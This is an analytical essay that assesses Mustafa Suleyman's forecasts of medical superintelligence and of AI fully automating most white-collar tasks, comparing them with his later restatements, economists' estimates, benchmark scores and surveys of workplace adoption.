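In Mayo Clinic's announcement of the Mayo model, Suleyman said that "frontier medical intelligence is around the corner". But FutureParty's newsletter item *Microsoft And Mayo Clinic Are Building A Medical AI Model* quotes him as saying that the model could take "many years" to train. If the newsletter quoted him correctly, this model will probably not fulfil the forecast by November 2028, so MAI-DxO or a successor would have to.

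He does not seem to have repeated the two-to-three-year deadline since. In October 2026, Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026) reported his view that AI could match doctors within a few years. That is weaker than the original forecast, because matching doctors is less than far exceeding them and "a few years" from October 2026 could run past 2028. But the wording is the outlet's, so it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

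### What would count as success

Suleyman has not named a test for medical superintelligence. The loosest reading of his essay requires only expert-level diagnosis across many fields. A supporter could argue that MAI-DxO met that standard in 2025, though Suleyman has not argued this himself. According to 박, he called the *Science* result an important step *towards* medical superintelligence, so by his own account a high score on simulated cases is not enough.

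A fair test of the forecast's diagnostic part would enrol every patient who came to several hospitals and clinics over some months, including people with nothing seriously wrong. The AI system and teams of specialists with all their usual resources would assess each patient separately, and researchers would later compare both assessments with the confirmed diagnosis. This part of the forecast would have come true if, in most fields of medicine, the system missed far fewer serious illnesses than the specialists did, without raising more false alarms. A system that only equalled the specialists would meet the essay's "expert level" but would hardly count as superintelligence.

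Testing the treatment part of the forecast requires a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients receive care with the system's help and researchers then compare deaths, complications and recoveries. If a journal again takes 16 months, results would have to be ready by July 2027 to appear by the November 2028 deadline. That is feasible for a study of diagnosis but leaves very little time for a trial that follows patients after treatment. Suleyman also told Reuters that the technology would increase life expectancy, which nobody will be able to check until many years after the deadline.

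## Automating most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months

The *Financial Times* published its interview with Suleyman on 11 February 2026. He said he expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He gave lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff as examples of people who sit at a computer all day. He predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, as quoted in *Microsoft AI CEO* on The Decoder, an AI news site unrelated to Patel's podcast. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

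Suleyman made two claims. The first is that AI will do a professional's task as well as the professional does. He gave no separate date for this, but AI can't fully automate a task it can't do, so his forecast requires the capability by August 2027 at the latest. The second is that employers will hand tasks over to AI, since a task is *fully automated* only when nobody does it by hand any more.

Many readers saw the forecast in headlines that blurred the capability claim with the automation claim. Briefly's *Microsoft AI CEO* referred to AI automating "virtually all" white-collar tasks, which combines the breadth of the first claim with the verb of the second. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported the wording accurately for Fortune, but under a headline about "all white-collar work". Fortune reran the story on 16 May with the same headline. Readers who counted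 18 months from that date would have arrived at November 2027, three months too late.

Suleyman's example was software engineering. He said many engineers already used "AI-assisted coding for the vast majority of their code production", and their role had shifted to debugging, scrutinising and strategy. This is a poor example of full automation, because engineers are still involved in assisted coding. But it suggests that in February he was already thinking of AI taking over tasks while the jobs continue.

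### A lawyer's week

The following figures are invented. They show a 40-hour week before AI, with four of the six tasks fully automated, and with AI doing the same four tasks while the lawyer checks the results:

| Task | Hours before | Fully automated | AI does it, lawyer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| First drafts of contracts and briefs | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Reviewing documents | 6 | 0 | 2 |
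| Email, billing and scheduling | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Advising clients | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Negotiation and court | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 20 |

In the middle column, AI has automated most of the tasks, but the job of lawyer still exists because clients need someone to advise them and appear in court. A firm with ten such lawyers now has only 120 hours of work a week for them, which three people could do. To keep all ten busy, the firm would need more than three times as much business. Whether it finds that business depends on how much more legal work people buy once legal work becomes cheaper.

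The last column includes checking, which takes eight hours a week and raises the number of lawyers the firm needs from three to five. Most people would call this a large change in how lawyers work, but it is not full automation.

The example also shows that "most" depends on how tasks are counted. AI does four of the six tasks, or 67%. If email, billing and scheduling count as three tasks instead of one, AI does six of eight, or 75%, though the work is the same. Counting hours avoids this problem, but an hour in court may be worth far more to the client than an hour of billing. Suleyman did not specify a measure.

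### "I said tasks"

In June, on Decoder, Patel read the automation sentence back to him and said it implied that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people would have no jobs a year later. Suleyman objected, "I said tasks." He gave sending an email, talking to a colleague and making a PowerPoint as examples, and said that automating them did not necessarily eliminate the role. Patel replied that the sentence named whole professions and did not distinguish between tasks and sub-tasks. He added that even on Suleyman's reading, a lawyer's job ought to look totally different within a year.

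Suleyman is right that he predicted AI would automate tasks, not jobs. The sentence about "professional tasks", which Patel did not read out, makes this clearer, and his remark about software engineers also supports this reading. But Patel's second point stands. A profession in which AI does most of the tasks by itself would look totally different even if every lawyer kept a job. Patel asked twice whether Suleyman still held to the timeline, and both times Suleyman answered by explaining what a task is.

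His June explanation also weakened the forecast in two ways unrelated to jobs. The February forecast covered most, if not all, of what professionals do, but in June he spoke of "narrow administrative menial tasks" and left the judgement to people, although human-level performance on nearly all professional tasks would require a good deal of judgement. He also said in June that people would do their work "faster and more efficiently", whereas in February he had said that AI would do the tasks. The June version sounds more like the last column of the table than the middle one.

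Several reporters thought Suleyman had retreated. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, wrote that he had reversed himself and now said AI wouldn't replace human workers. This overstates the change, since he had not forecast the end of jobs in February and did not rule it out in June. He told Patel that AI would automate more and more "tasks, jobs, roles", whether it took a few years or 20. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, grouped him with Altman and with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had both softened their warnings in May. Altman had admitted that he was wrong to expect AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and said his intuitions "were just off". Suleyman admitted no mistake and told Patel that his beliefs had not changed in six months.

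His earlier statements partly support him. In January 2024, two months before he joined Microsoft, he called AI "fundamentally labor replacing" over the long term, according to Fortune (2024). In November 2025 he discussed structural unemployment by 2050 on the Silicon Valley Girl podcast, as summarised in The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025). Structural unemployment persists because the economy no longer needs the skills that workers have. All of these remarks are consistent with expecting AI to take over tasks within 18 months and jobs over decades.

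He also gave Patel a reason to expect the jobs to last. Email and similar tools were supposed to save time, but they made people busier and more available. If AI makes each attempt at something cheaper, people will make more attempts, and somebody has to choose between the results. This is plausible, but it depends on demand, which differs between professions. A company may well test 20 marketing campaigns where it used to test two, but it will still file one set of annual accounts however cheap accounting becomes.

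The politics had also changed. Patel pointed to graduates booing speakers who praised AI and to local bans on data centres, and suspected that the whole industry was softening its message in response. Two days after the podcast came out, Microsoft's *AI, jobs, and the next generation* (2026) said that young people's answer to those in the technology sector who seemed to want "a future where computers replace jobs and AI becomes more capable than people" was "not so fast". The purpose of Suleyman's superintelligence team is to make AI more capable than people. This pressure very likely affected his choice of words, whatever he believed.

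### Acemoglu's 5% and the December forecast

On 6 October Suleyman posted on X a forecast by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, that AI would replace only about 5% of human work within ten years. IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026) reported the post alongside his February forecast. The figure came from Acemoglu's July essay in *The Humanist Review of AI*. Microsoft AI funds the magazine and Suleyman is its publisher, according to magCulture's *The Humanist Review of AI #1*. A publisher may promote an essay without agreeing with it, so the post is weak evidence that Suleyman had accepted the forecast.

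Acemoglu reached his 5% estimate in two steps. He expected that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of the work in the American economy. He judged from the spread of electricity, computers and earlier image-recognition software that companies would automate only about a quarter of this work within ten years, or 5% of the total. Lichtenberg (2026), in a June article about Acemoglu, described the 5% as tasks that companies will automate profitably. This adds a condition, because a firm may leave a task to people if rebuilding its procedures would cost more than it saved.

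He expects delay because a technology has to be fitted into organisations. New York and London had central power stations by 1881, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. Full automation also requires eliminating the last few errors. He said he has used dictation software since 1997, when it was already about 95% accurate. A later version was said to be 99% accurate, but the remaining 1% can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so he still has to proofread every message.

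Acemoglu made the estimate in 2024 and concedes that models have since improved much faster than he and many others expected, which is a reason to raise the 20%. The improvement has less effect on the second step, because an accounting department would still have to reorganise to use better models, though it would have to reorganise less around a sufficiently reliable one.

Acemoglu's percentages also refer to all work, while Suleyman's forecast covers only office work. If office work at a computer makes up 40% of all work, Acemoglu's 20% would be half of it, which is close to Suleyman's "most". But the 5% would be only an eighth of office work, and only after ten years. Suleyman's claim about capability can therefore be roughly true alongside Acemoglu's estimate, but his claim about automation can't be true if Acemoglu is even approximately right.

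Suleyman restated the forecast again on 7 December. He said AI would exceed human performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and "certainly by '28". Lichtenberg called this "slightly roomier" than the February forecast. If "by '28" includes all of 2028, the latest possible date is more than 16 months later than it was in February.

| Date | What AI does | How much work | Deadline |
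|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, capability | Matches people | Most, if not all, professional tasks | August 2027 at the latest, by implication |
| February 2026, automation | Takes over fully | Most white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 |
| June 2026 | Makes work faster; roles may remain | A growing number of tasks | None |
| October 2026 (Acemoglu's estimate) | Replaces people | About 5% of all work | Ten years |
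| December 2026 | Exceeds people | Many, if not most, digital knowledge tasks | 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Suleyman's December forecast covers fewer tasks than his February claim about capability and allows more time, but it sets a higher standard because AI has to beat people, not just equal them. It is a much smaller promise than his February claim about automation, because he no longer said that anyone would hand the tasks over to AI.

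The difference between capability and adoption reconciles every row except the second. It would reconcile that one too if Suleyman meant "could be automated" when he said "will be fully automated", and people do speak loosely in interviews. But he has not made that correction. In June he defended the word "tasks", which didn't need correcting, and did not revise "fully automated".

### How commentators judged it

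Some people in the industry made similar predictions. Angelo compared the forecast with an essay from the same week by Matt Shumer, an AI researcher, who likened February 2026 to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached America. Amodei had predicted that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years. According to The Decoder, he expected AI to overtake people in many fields within a year or two, but thought the labour market would adjust more slowly. Suleyman's claim about AI's capabilities was similar, but he didn't mention this delay. Nadella also expected AI to take over existing cognitive tasks, but thought that new and more demanding ones would replace them.

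Angelo was sceptical because of the results so far. A 2025 Thomson Reuters report had found that lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on narrow tasks such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity. In a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, software developers took about 20% longer with AI than without it. In February, these findings were fair evidence that offices were far from automating most of their work. They are now out of date as evidence of what AI can do, because they describe people working with the tools of 2025.

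Michael Davis, a research fellow in law, criticized the forecast on different grounds in an essay for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). He took it to mean that AI would absorb whole jobs, which is the misreading Suleyman later complained about. His better argument was about what counts as a task. Davis thought Suleyman had rote work in mind, such as writing documents, filling in spreadsheets and looking things up. Suleyman expected AI to diagnose patients while doctors concentrated on caring for them, and Davis answered that caring for patients is a doctor's most fundamental professional task. The objection applies to the forecast generally, because if whatever AI cannot do counts as the human part of the job rather than as a task, AI will always have automated most of the tasks.

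The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) made a related complaint about such predictions in general, that they show how little people appreciate what others' jobs involve. It added that AI's extra output could create more work in co-ordination and decision-making. Acemoglu likewise thinks technology leaders underrate human skill. Underrating other people's work may explain some of the confidence in the forecasts, but it doesn't refute them, because someone who underestimates a lawyer's work can still be right that AI will soon do it.

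*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) makes the most direct case for delay. Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI begins to improve itself. He still expects future jobs to be radically different. His argument counts against Suleyman's automation date but barely affects the capability claim.

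### What AI can do, and what offices do with it

The best single measure of the capability claim is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

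This is a remarkable rise in 13 months, and it makes the capability claim much more credible than it looked in February. Another gain as large as the last, about 20 points, would take the score past 60%. The index may understate AI's ability on individual tasks, because a project consists of several tasks and one bad mistake can spoil the whole project. On the other hand, a freelance project usually comes with a written brief and ends with a delivery, while an accountant or project manager inside a company often has to work out what is needed from colleagues who disagree about it.

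A score of 41% is also much less useful for full automation than it sounds. If an agent completes 100 projects and 41 are good enough, the employer still has to find out which 41. Without an easy way to tell, someone must check all 100, which is the situation in the last column of the lawyer's table.

Adoption is much further behind. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and even among computing and publishing firms the share is only a little above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. Both surveys include non-office businesses and workers, so the white-collar figures are probably higher. Employees might also not report tasks that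 software performs entirely in the background. But adoption would have to accelerate enormously for most office tasks to be fully automated by August 2027, and the Census figures show use rising gradually.

Usage figures can also overstate the benefit of AI. Patel told Suleyman that Amazon had taken down a leaderboard of AI use because people were cheating by using more than they needed, and that Uber seemed to have spent its AI budget for the year without seeing the value. Suleyman replied that such mistakes were inevitable and that people told him every day how AI had transformed their work. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Companies that had fully automated most of their office tasks would surely have seen such an effect.

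Suleyman rejects the reading of his forecast as a prediction of job losses, and employment figures test that reading more than the forecast itself. Angelo cited a count of about 55,000 job cuts related to AI in 2025, but such counts depend on the reasons employers give, and Microsoft cut 15,000 jobs that year without giving AI as the reason. Call centres offer a clearer case, because chatbots can do much of their work. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, a modest decline over nearly three years for an occupation this exposed. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.
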